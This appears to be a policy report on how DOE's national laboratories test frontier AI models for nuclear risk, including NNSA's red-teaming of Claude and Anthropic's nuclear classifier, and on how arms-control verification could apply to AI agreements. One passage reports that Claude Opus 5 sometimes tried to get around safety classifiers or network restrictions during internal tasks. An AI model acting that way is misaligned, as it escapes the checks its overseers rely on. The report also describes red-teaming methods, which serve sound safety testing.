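The warning about weak partners is convincing as a general point, but the analysis doesn't cite a case in which spies reached a laboratory through an AI company. The escalation argument is more speculative. AI companies were already targets of foreign spies before they worked with the laboratories, so a partnership endangers their model weights less than it may seem. A model on a closed machine such as Venado avoids most of the connections Wentz has in mind, so his argument applies better to shared, unclassified systems.

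Wentz wants to keep the partnerships because he thinks AI could help find faults in the nuclear stockpile and detect cyberattacks. He recommends strict identity checks for the shared data platform and keeping the most sensitive information inside the laboratories. He also wants the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more intelligence about threats and faster help after an attack. This last proposal would do the most to protect the copies of the weights that are easiest to steal, and it would work under any lead agency.

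### What secrecy costs

DOE's clearance rules make it hard to prepare for a sudden increase in testing. They forbid officials to process clearances to build up a pool of cleared employees or for unspecified future classified work. This is sensible if the aim is to limit the number of people with access. But AI developers may offer a new model for testing only weeks before its release, and a full background investigation often takes months. DOE can grant temporary access in urgent cases and accept investigations by other agencies, so the delay won't always prevent testing. A testing programme would still do better to give its experts permanent, defined jobs than to recruit them for each model.

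Classified work also takes computers and people away from open research. When Venado moved to the classified network, a number of scientific projects lost access to it. Vox gives this as a big reason Los Alamos plans two new machines, one of them for less sensitive science. An AI security team that moved its work onto a classified system could likewise study nuclear questions properly, but it would lose most of its academic collaborators and could publish much less.

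The public would have to take many of the results on trust. If a laboratory reported that a model gave no useful help with nuclear weapons, outside scientists couldn't repeat the test or examine the questions. Members of Congress can see Restricted Data without a background investigation if they need it for their work, but their staff, who do much of the detailed oversight, have to apply for clearance. Even basic documents about government work with AI companies can be hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue for the military records on the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that it used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

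A developer's cleared employees could formally challenge DOE's decision to classify a finding as Restricted Data. DOE's Director of Classification would consider the challenge, and another DOE official would make the final decision on appeal. An interagency panel hears appeals about information classified under the executive order, but not about Restricted Data. If DOE led the nuclear testing of AI models, it would run the tests, decide how much of the results to release and rule on challenges to that decision.

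## How the laboratories test AI models for nuclear risk

In April 2024 NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model to see whether people could misuse it to help develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the tests public that November. These tests are the best-documented case of a DOE agency testing a frontier model. Anthropic has since described the method in some detail without disclosing what the testers found.

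### From access to findings

An evaluation starts when the developer gives the testers access to a model. Anthropic put Claude in a Top Secret environment, which it believes was a first for a frontier model. Marina Favaro, who oversees Anthropic's national security policy, told WIRED that NNSA then tested "successive Claude models in their secure cloud environment", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*. NNSA has to repeat the tests because a result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

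A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Cleared experts then test the model. The White House's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security asked NNSA to develop two ways of doing this. In an automated evaluation, software asks the model a fixed set of questions and scores the replies, so testers can quickly repeat it for each new release. In human-led red-teaming, an expert questions the model and follows up on promising replies. Automated evaluation works well for questions with a known answer, but an expert is better at noticing a partly wrong reply that would still save a weapons programme a year of work.

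Libraries contain a lot of accurate nuclear physics, so a correct answer is not necessarily dangerous. The expert has to judge whether the model adds anything to what is already public and whether the additions are correct. Checking them may require Restricted Data.

OpenAI's tests of its o1 model show how much a company can learn without classified data. Nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. OpenAI also tested the model on difficult questions about expert knowledge and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. The questions drew only on unclassified information, some of it potentially sensitive, so OpenAI could learn that o1 knew a lot about the subject but not how its answers compared with an actual weapon design.

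The hardest step is then reporting the findings to the company, because even a short verdict on a model's answer can reveal a secret. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said in August 2025 that NNSA had developed the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it.

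An indicator describes a kind of conversation, so the company can act on it without learning whether any particular answer from the model was right. For example, an indicator might mark questions about making a weapon component as more worrying than questions about how a reactor generates electricity.

The list reveals which subjects worry the government, so NNSA presumably left out any indicator that would point to a secret. If so, Anthropic's defences will be weakest on the subjects that only people with security clearances know to be dangerous. Anthropic can't check for these gaps, and NNSA can't describe them to most of the company's staff.

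### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels them as worrying or harmless. It was meant to catch people seeking help with weapons without flagging students, doctors or nuclear engineers.

NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these from examples NNSA provided, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the system and repeated the process.

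The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful. With no false alarms, the 3.8% of all prompts that it mislabeled must be the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones that it missed, and 3.8 is about 73% of 5.2. In a set of 300, about 219 prompts would be harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11 of the harmful ones.

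The test's 81 harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of these 81. A false-alarm rate of 1% would be consistent with the test result.

Even a 1% false positive rate would matter a great deal, because nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose users have a million such conversations and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier with a 94.8% detection rate would catch about 95 of the 100, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one in a hundred flagged conversations would be dangerous.

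The classifier raised no false alarms in testing, but it raised some when Anthropic applied it to real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier is therefore more useful for initial screening than for final decisions.

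Missed conversations are harder to measure than false alarms. Anthropic can find false alarms by reviewing what the classifier flagged, but it has no such way to find dangerous conversations that the classifier passed. The test prompts can't show how many it misses either, because they were based on NNSA's examples and would probably share any gaps in its list. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whether the final scores came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to adjust the system. The 94.8% figure is best read as a measure of how well Anthropic turned NNSA's guidance into software.

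The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from outside the test set, which Anthropic's own red team sent to Claude without knowing that the classifier was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts. It also described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If that share were half, the classifier would catch about 47% of dangerous conversations, even if its detection rate were as high as in the test set.

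Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, doubts that the classifier is useful. She has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

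This objection addresses only the danger that Claude might recite a secret. A model can also help by explaining public sources, combining them or working through a calculation. The original science of the bomb is about 80 years old, and much of it is public. Weapons scientists at Los Alamos find OpenAI's o3 useful, although they are experts who can spot its mistakes, and a terrorist group might not be able to. Khlaaf's objection is stronger if her point is about evidence, because outsiders can't tell without NNSA's findings whether Claude ever gave the testers anything that would help a weapons programme.

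Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. If NNSA let them see the indicator list, they could use it without repeating the year of testing. The list may be the most valuable thing NNSA has produced for AI companies so far, because it takes little effort to reuse and no company could have written it alone.

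The documents that companies publish with new models give less prominence to nuclear risk. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, has one heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The corresponding part of Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers only chemical and biological weapons. The July card's headings name the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester of cyber abilities and alignment, but not NNSA or any American laboratory.

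### What the 2024 memorandum asked of NNSA

The White House memorandum was meant to turn the arrangement with Anthropic into a regular government service. It gave NNSA 120 days, until February 2025, to seek to develop a system for rapidly testing models for nuclear and radiological risk. The system was to include classified and unclassified computers and the legal and technical tools to move a company's model onto them safely.

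DOE was supposed to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model by April 2025, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it. The testers had to examine the model largely as it was and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which means training it further on selected material. Testing a fine-tuned model gives a better idea of what a foreign weapons programme could do with a stolen copy. A copy trained on Restricted Data would have to stay on a classified system.

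DOE then had to send the president an assessment by July 2025 and at least once a year afterwards. Each assessment was to summarise the findings, recommend any corrective action and state whether the scientific methods were good enough. The last requirement is sensible, because a poor test that finds no problem could be worse than no test. But the memorandum gave DOE no power to make a company hand over a model or fix a fault.

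The process could also be slow compared with a product launch. NNSA might take 30 days to test a model, and the memorandum allowed another 30 days to share the results with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The institute was the main channel for warning developers that a model could seriously endanger public safety. A developer might therefore not hear about a problem until two months after handing over the model, unless NNSA worked faster or spoke to the company directly, as it did with Anthropic.

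All these deadlines fell after President Biden left office. A presidential memorandum is a weak basis for a permanent testing programme, because a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

A political dispute has also put the work with Anthropic in doubt. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out. NNSA responded that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's products (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, March 2026).

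The dispute had nothing to do with whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A sensible rule would separate buying a model from testing it for danger, since the government may have more reason to test a model when it distrusts the developer. As long as testing depends on a voluntary partnership, either side can end it for unrelated reasons.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The nuclear testers are part of a wider government effort through Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce that the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. The original members came from the departments of Energy, Defense (including the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the three weapons laboratories among the department's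 ten members, along with Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River.

The members agreed to develop new tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming together. The work was to cover nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional weapons.

TRAINS outlasted the change of president and was still active in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce, according to NIST. NIST does not break down the evaluations by type of risk, so the total is not good evidence that NNSA has been active.

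This arrangement gives developers one office to deal with, but NNSA may depend on another department to bring it the models.

### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

NNSA's secret knowledge helps much less with biological weapons, and the memorandum gave DOE a smaller role there. DOE had to set up a pilot project by July 2025 that could run classified tests of AI models for chemical and biological risks. It also had to work with the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute to plan future tests. Homeland Security was to help interpret the results.

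The best biological test depends on who might misuse the model. A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it would significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. An uplift trial can test this by comparing how well people do with and without the model. These trials need volunteers and careful experimental design, and weapons designers have no special advantage in running them. A model meets the higher threshold if it could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The laboratories' senior scientists could be more useful in testing for this, because few other people could tell whether the model's advice was good.

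Testing AI models for biological risk in secret also carries a diplomatic risk that testing them for nuclear risk mostly avoids. Treaties ban the development of biological and chemical weapons outright, so other countries might mistake a classified test for a weapons programme. The White House memorandum called for safeguards against such misunderstandings. A health agency or civilian institute might be able to reassure other countries more easily than the department that maintains US nuclear warheads could.

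In cybersecurity, testers can often check a model's work automatically because an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails, so they have less need for an expert to judge each answer. The memorandum gave classified cyber testing to the NSA, and intelligence agencies have since worked directly with Anthropic. In one exercise, Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, though it didn't necessarily exploit them in that time, according to an unnamed official in NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*.

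DOE has a stronger claim to lead on the cybersecurity of the electricity grid. In April 2026, DOE and Lawrence Livermore announced Mjölnir, a platform for testing AI models that energy companies might use. Utilities, grid operators, equipment suppliers and researchers can upload a model and attack it in a controlled setting. The platform measures how easily an attacker could manipulate the model or make it leak information, and lets users compare models on the same terms, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

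Mjölnir tests whether an attacker could harm a utility through its AI system, so it isn't a national security review of frontier models. NNSA's red-teaming tests whether an AI system could help an attacker, and a model could do very well on one test and badly on the other. Mjölnir does show that Livermore can build a testing service for outside users, and that experience would help if DOE had to test models from many companies.

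The laboratories' nuclear expertise is least relevant to loss of control, the risk that an AI system will act against its operators' wishes. Testers have to watch what a model does over long tasks and, ideally, examine its internal workings and how the developer trained it, rather than have a weapons scientist check its answers for secret information. The memorandum assigned tests of autonomous malicious behaviour to the AI Safety Institute.

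Outside testers may also see too little of a model's behaviour to catch rare problems. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions while completing tasks for users inside the company. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 outputs from comparable tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The laboratories have the computers to generate that many outputs, but they would need the developer's help to make the tasks realistic and recognise what went wrong.

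## Using the laboratories' arms control verification skills for AI agreements

NNSA and Anthropic could develop a nuclear classifier together because both wanted it to work. But an inspector checking a rival country's compliance with an agreement has to guard against cheating, while the rival has to guard against spying. Scientists at DOE's weapons laboratories have worked on both problems since the Cold War. Their methods for confirming a fact without revealing secrets could be useful for an AI agreement, but their instruments for detecting radiation and explosions would help much less.

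### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to check the limit. Scientists can use seismometers to estimate the yield, or explosive power, of a distant test, but the signal's strength also depends on the rock around the bomb. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, an estimate of 150 kilotons might come from a legal test of 75 or an illegal one of 300.

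The Reagan administration considered such estimates too inaccurate and wanted to measure explosions at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electronics track the remaining length by timing pulses that bounce back from the crushed end. A more powerful explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield.

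In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two governments then agreed to explode one bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and both sides measured each explosion in August and September 1988. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the administration said the tests had shown that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

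This is good evidence that laboratory scientists can remove a technical obstacle to an agreement. But the governments had already agreed on the limit long before, and relations had improved since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists rather than any monitoring procedure. American and Chinese scientists who tried something similar for AI would have no agreed limit to check.

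### Watching, counting and sealing

Since the 1960s, Los Alamos and Sandia have built satellite sensors for spotting nuclear explosions. The sensors detect the two quick flashes that an explosion in the atmosphere produces, because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent again. Underground tests produce no visible flash, but seismologists can usually distinguish them from earthquakes by their seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other.

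An international network of 300 sensor stations monitors the ground, oceans and air for signs of nuclear tests. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a study Baker did mostly as a contractor for OpenAI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. Each country declares how much of this material it has and where. Inspectors then count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and take samples. Los Alamos has trained IAEA inspectors in these measurements for decades, and Brookhaven published the textbook that Baker uses as a main source on the agency's methods.

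Inspectors can't watch every container all the time, so they also use cameras and tamper-indicating seals. A seal shows the next inspector whether someone has opened the container, though it doesn't stop anyone from doing so. In one design from Sandia, the inspector passes a loop of optical fibres through the lid and closes the ends inside a small plastic body, where a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light passing through the others makes a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern and checks on the next visit that it hasn't changed.

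Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of the three kinds of nuclear treaty: treaties that prohibit the spread of weapons, limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, or ban tests. But few countries are known to have tried to cheat these systems, and earlier systems did worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting only the sites they had declared. The agency later gained the right to visit almost any location in countries that accept an extra agreement.

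The laboratories didn't achieve this record alone. The Pentagon ran the American inspection teams under the main treaties with Moscow, and those teams relied mostly on counting and measuring lengths. Intelligence agencies did most of the work of finding hidden sites. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, and in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. The history of nuclear verification therefore supports having DOE supply instruments and experts more than it supports putting DOE in charge.

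### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that an object is a real warhead. They could do this by measuring its radiation, but detailed measurements would also reveal secrets about the design. To prevent this, the laboratories have developed information barriers, which are closed boxes containing a detector and a small computer. The device measures the object, compares the result with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

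The host fears that the box stores or transmits the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green every time. The two sides can reduce these fears by examining the design together, building several copies, and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. The inspector can also test the box on an object with known properties.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the equipment never records the secret. They adapted a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof, which is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldston had directed the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, one of DOE's 17 national laboratories.

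The inspectors fire neutrons through the object at an array of detectors, which form one bubble for each neutron they register. Suppose 300 neutrons would register behind a dense part of a real warhead and 700 behind a thin part. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detector behind the dense part with 700 bubbles and the one behind the thin part with 300, and does the same kind of calculation for every other detector. If the object is a real warhead, every detector ends up with 1,000 bubbles, apart from random variation. The inspectors see a uniform result and learn nothing about the warhead's shape. A fake would let through a different pattern of neutrons, so some totals would differ from 1,000.

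The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a warhead they trust, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which set goes with which object. A host who has prepared one set for the fake will be caught half the time. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

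No arms control treaty has yet relied on either method to verify that warheads were dismantled. Work on these methods is still the laboratories' most relevant experience for AI, because a company might accept an inspection if it didn't have to show its model to a rival.

### What an AI agreement would need checked

Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation unless it first passes a safety test. Inspectors would need to know where each country's AI chips are, how much computation each site performs and what kind of work it is doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. That agreement would also depend on tracking chips and checking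 their use.

Locating chips is the most familiar problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that inspectors visit data centres and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the owner's records. It assigns the work to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls chip exports, or to accredited auditors. The laboratories could help by designing seals and labels that are hard to copy, but DOE has no obvious advantage in checking serial numbers. The paper warns that smugglers can forge inspections, and cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to send chips to China.

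Finding out what the chips have done is harder. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each chip occasionally record part of the model it is working on, at random times so that the owner can't prepare. The chip's built-in software would convert the model's weights at that moment into a hash, a short string of digits. Even a slight change to the weights would give a different hash, and nobody could work out the weights from the hash alone.

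The company keeps a full record of its training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the company must produce a record that accounts for it. The two sides then repeat part of the training on computers they both trust and check that it produces the same weights. The inspector can establish how large the run was and whether it used forbidden data, ideally without seeing the model. Information barriers in warhead inspections have the same aim, but they use a sealed box, while this method relies largely on mathematics.

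Shavit acknowledges that the proposed scheme has unsolved problems. Companies already owned hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2023, many without the necessary security features. These chips also run other demanding programs, such as climate models, and there was no simple way to tell those programs from AI training. Until there is one, Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring, and a cheater would want to use those chips.

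*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, so if one fails, another may still detect a violation. One uses security features built into the chips, another uses separate devices that intercept data passing between chips, and a third uses sensors that measure physical signs of activity such as power consumption. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

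The power sensors work a little like CORRTEX, estimating the size of a hidden process from a physical effect. If a site has 100,000 H100 chips and the sensors can be wrong by 10%, the company could hide the work of about 10,000 chips. At 35% of their peak speed, those chips would need about four and a half years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, the size used in earlier examples, so one site could hide little of importance. A government that secretly coordinated 20 such sites could in principle finish the run in under three months, although training one model across so many sites is technically difficult.

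Baker and colleagues think that countries could use whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but that a determined government could probably evade the technical methods until researchers improve them. The research they list includes tamper-proof server enclosures, sensors and small computing clusters that rival countries could guard together. They suggest possible funders such as AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DOE would be a sensible addition, because Sandia already designs tamper-indicating equipment and the laboratories have large computers to test it on. One laboratory could run a forbidden computing job while a team from another tried to detect it.

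The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One option would be to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse sensitive records without exposing them. The study concludes that the prospects are much worse for AI inside weapons and other mobile devices, where inspectors would face severe political resistance.

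### How far random inspections can go

Inspectors can detect violations without examining every chip. Suppose 1% of a country's chips have done forbidden work, and inspectors check 300 chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of being compliant, so the chance that all 300 are compliant is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip that has done forbidden work. The chance is almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million, as long as 1% of them have done forbidden work.

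Larger training runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. Shavit estimates that 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ calculations within 30 days of its end. This assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. By the same reasoning, a run 50 times as large (5 × 10²⁶ calculations) would require about 4,600 inspections a year, or five inspectors.

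These encouraging figures assume that the inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from and that they recognise forbidden work when they find it. If a fraction *q* of the listed chips did forbidden work and inspecting such a chip exposes it with probability *r*, checking *n* chips detects at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ. The example above took *q* as 1% and *r* as 100%.

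Hidden sites reduce *q*. If the country moves half of the chips it is using to violate the agreement to a secret data centre, the chance of detection with 300 inspections falls from 95% to about 78%. If it moves all of them, the chance is zero, however many listed chips the inspectors check. The IAEA had the same difficulty in Iraq, where more careful counting at the declared sites would not have revealed the undeclared ones.

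False logs reduce *r*. If forged records fool the inspectors nine times out of ten, 300 inspections have only about a 26% chance of success, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to restore it to 95%. This estimate may be too optimistic because it assumes that each forgery succeeds or fails independently. A flaw in the chips' software would probably let a cheat forge every log in the same way, and then more inspections wouldn't help.

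Inspectors can partly protect themselves by examining the chips for physical damage, since most attacks on a chip's hardware leave marks. The laboratories' experience with seals would help with this. A software attack might leave no marks, and finding one would require computer security specialists. The NSA and the chip makers probably have more of these specialists than DOE does.

### Where the nuclear methods fit

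| Nuclear technique | Possible use for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and seismic stations | Finding undeclared data centres | Training a model causes no flash or shock wave |
| IAEA accounting | Tracking chips by serial number | Owners may already hold chips that nobody has listed |
| Tamper-indicating seals | Protecting servers and monitoring devices | New software can change a chip's work while the seal stays intact |
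| CORRTEX | Estimating a site's computation from its power use | Power use alone doesn't identify the work |
| Information barriers and zero-knowledge tests | Checking a model or training run without revealing it | Code and models change too often to serve as a fixed reference |

The most serious difference from nuclear verification is the lack of radiation. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter tiny particles, so an inspector can wipe a surface with a cloth and have a laboratory work out what happened there. A chip holds no comparable trace once its owner has erased its memory. Satellites may reveal a very large data centre from its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Intelligence agencies would probably still be responsible for finding suspicious sites, with laboratory engineers helping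 to interpret the evidence.

A warhead design can stay the same for decades, so one warhead can serve as the standard for checking another, but AI developers change their programs all the time. Better methods also let them train an equally capable model with less computation, so a computation limit that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests automatically reviewing the code on monitored chips to check that it uses only known algorithms or ones irrelevant to frontier AI. Such a review couldn't detect research in a secret data centre, and inspectors would still have to agree on which new ideas to forbid.

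An AI violation is also harder to reverse. Inspectors who find an illegal missile can watch its owner destroy it. If they discover an illegal training run a month after it ends, the developer may already have copied the weights, and inspectors have no reliable way to find every copy. Inspections would have to be fast enough to catch a run before it finished. Baker reports that in 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with its strongest agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

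The IAEA already inspects many privately owned nuclear plants, so private ownership alone need not rule out inspecting data centres. During negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the countries with nuclear weapons volunteered to accept inspections of their own commercial plants, which eased fears that inspections would put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. Data centres are harder to inspect because they contain the developer's most valuable property and often its customers' data. One solution would be to remove the storage drives from a server and take the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors never enter the building.

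Simple inspections could start before the more advanced technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand, since the strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

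### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. At a summit in September 2026, they established what the White House calls the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither arrangement requires either country to let anyone inspect its chips or models.

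DOE has no announced role in the dialogue. The White House document doesn't specify which agencies will run the incident channel or which incidents it will cover, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most visible American official. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The laboratories could be involved in that exchange, but CAISI does more of this testing.

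Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump also said during the visit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* (in Portuguese). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". DOE's verification skills are therefore a reason to fund research now, but a weak reason to put the department in charge of AI security.

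The incident channel may create a smaller verification problem much sooner. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Washington said it was an accident, Beijing would want evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. The company would want to keep its model secret, and US officials would want to protect their intelligence sources. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents. He expects technical staff to run the channel, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

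The laboratories could help those staff work out what evidence would convince the other side without giving away too much. The two countries could practise on an invented incident, with each side preparing evidence and the other checking it for forgery. Like the 1988 experiment, this would test the methods before either government had to depend on them, and it wouldn't require a treaty.

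## The FASST proposal of 2024 and why Congress did not fund it

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) was DOE's main AI proposal under President Biden. Its Senate sponsors wanted to spend $12 billion on it over five years, whereas testing a finished model costs little and practising for an AI incident would too. FASST was chiefly a plan to build AI models for science and put them to use. It included some research on the dangers of AI, but it would have given DOE no power over the companies that make frontier models.

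### The laboratories' pitch

FASST grew out of a 200-page report that laboratory staff published in the summer of 2023 and then used to brief Congress. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised one briefing for the whole Senate, according to Taylor. The laboratories wanted to build AI models that could draw together the research on a scientific problem, imitate slow simulations at much higher speed, and control machines such as particle accelerators. They also suggested using AI-generated designs as a starting point for new nuclear weapons systems. DOE would thus have been developing an ability for its own use that NNSA tries to keep out of commercial models.

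The laboratories needed a new project. Their $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project was nearly over, and DOE's scientific computing advisers warned that uncertainty about what came next might drive the project's staff to private companies. Rick Stevens of Argonne said the AI initiative could be several times as large. The need for a successor helps explain why FASST looked so much like the exascale project, with very large computers and big teams writing scientific software, though it doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

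Funding was in doubt from the start. Congress had just capped federal spending, and both chambers were proposing to cut the annual budget for DOE's scientific computing programme by 5%, to just over $1 billion. Dan Reed, who chaired the advisory committee, thought only emergency funding outside the normal budget was viable. Stevens hoped for a special appropriation as early as fiscal year 2024, perhaps in a follow-up to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised chip factories.

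Supporters also cited security. In September 2023, Rick Stevens urged the Senate energy committee to support a national AI capability that people could trust (*Testimony of Rick Stevens*, 2023). He warned that a small group working in secret could use powerful AI to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat, according to PBS's *Watch live*.

### The four parts of FASST

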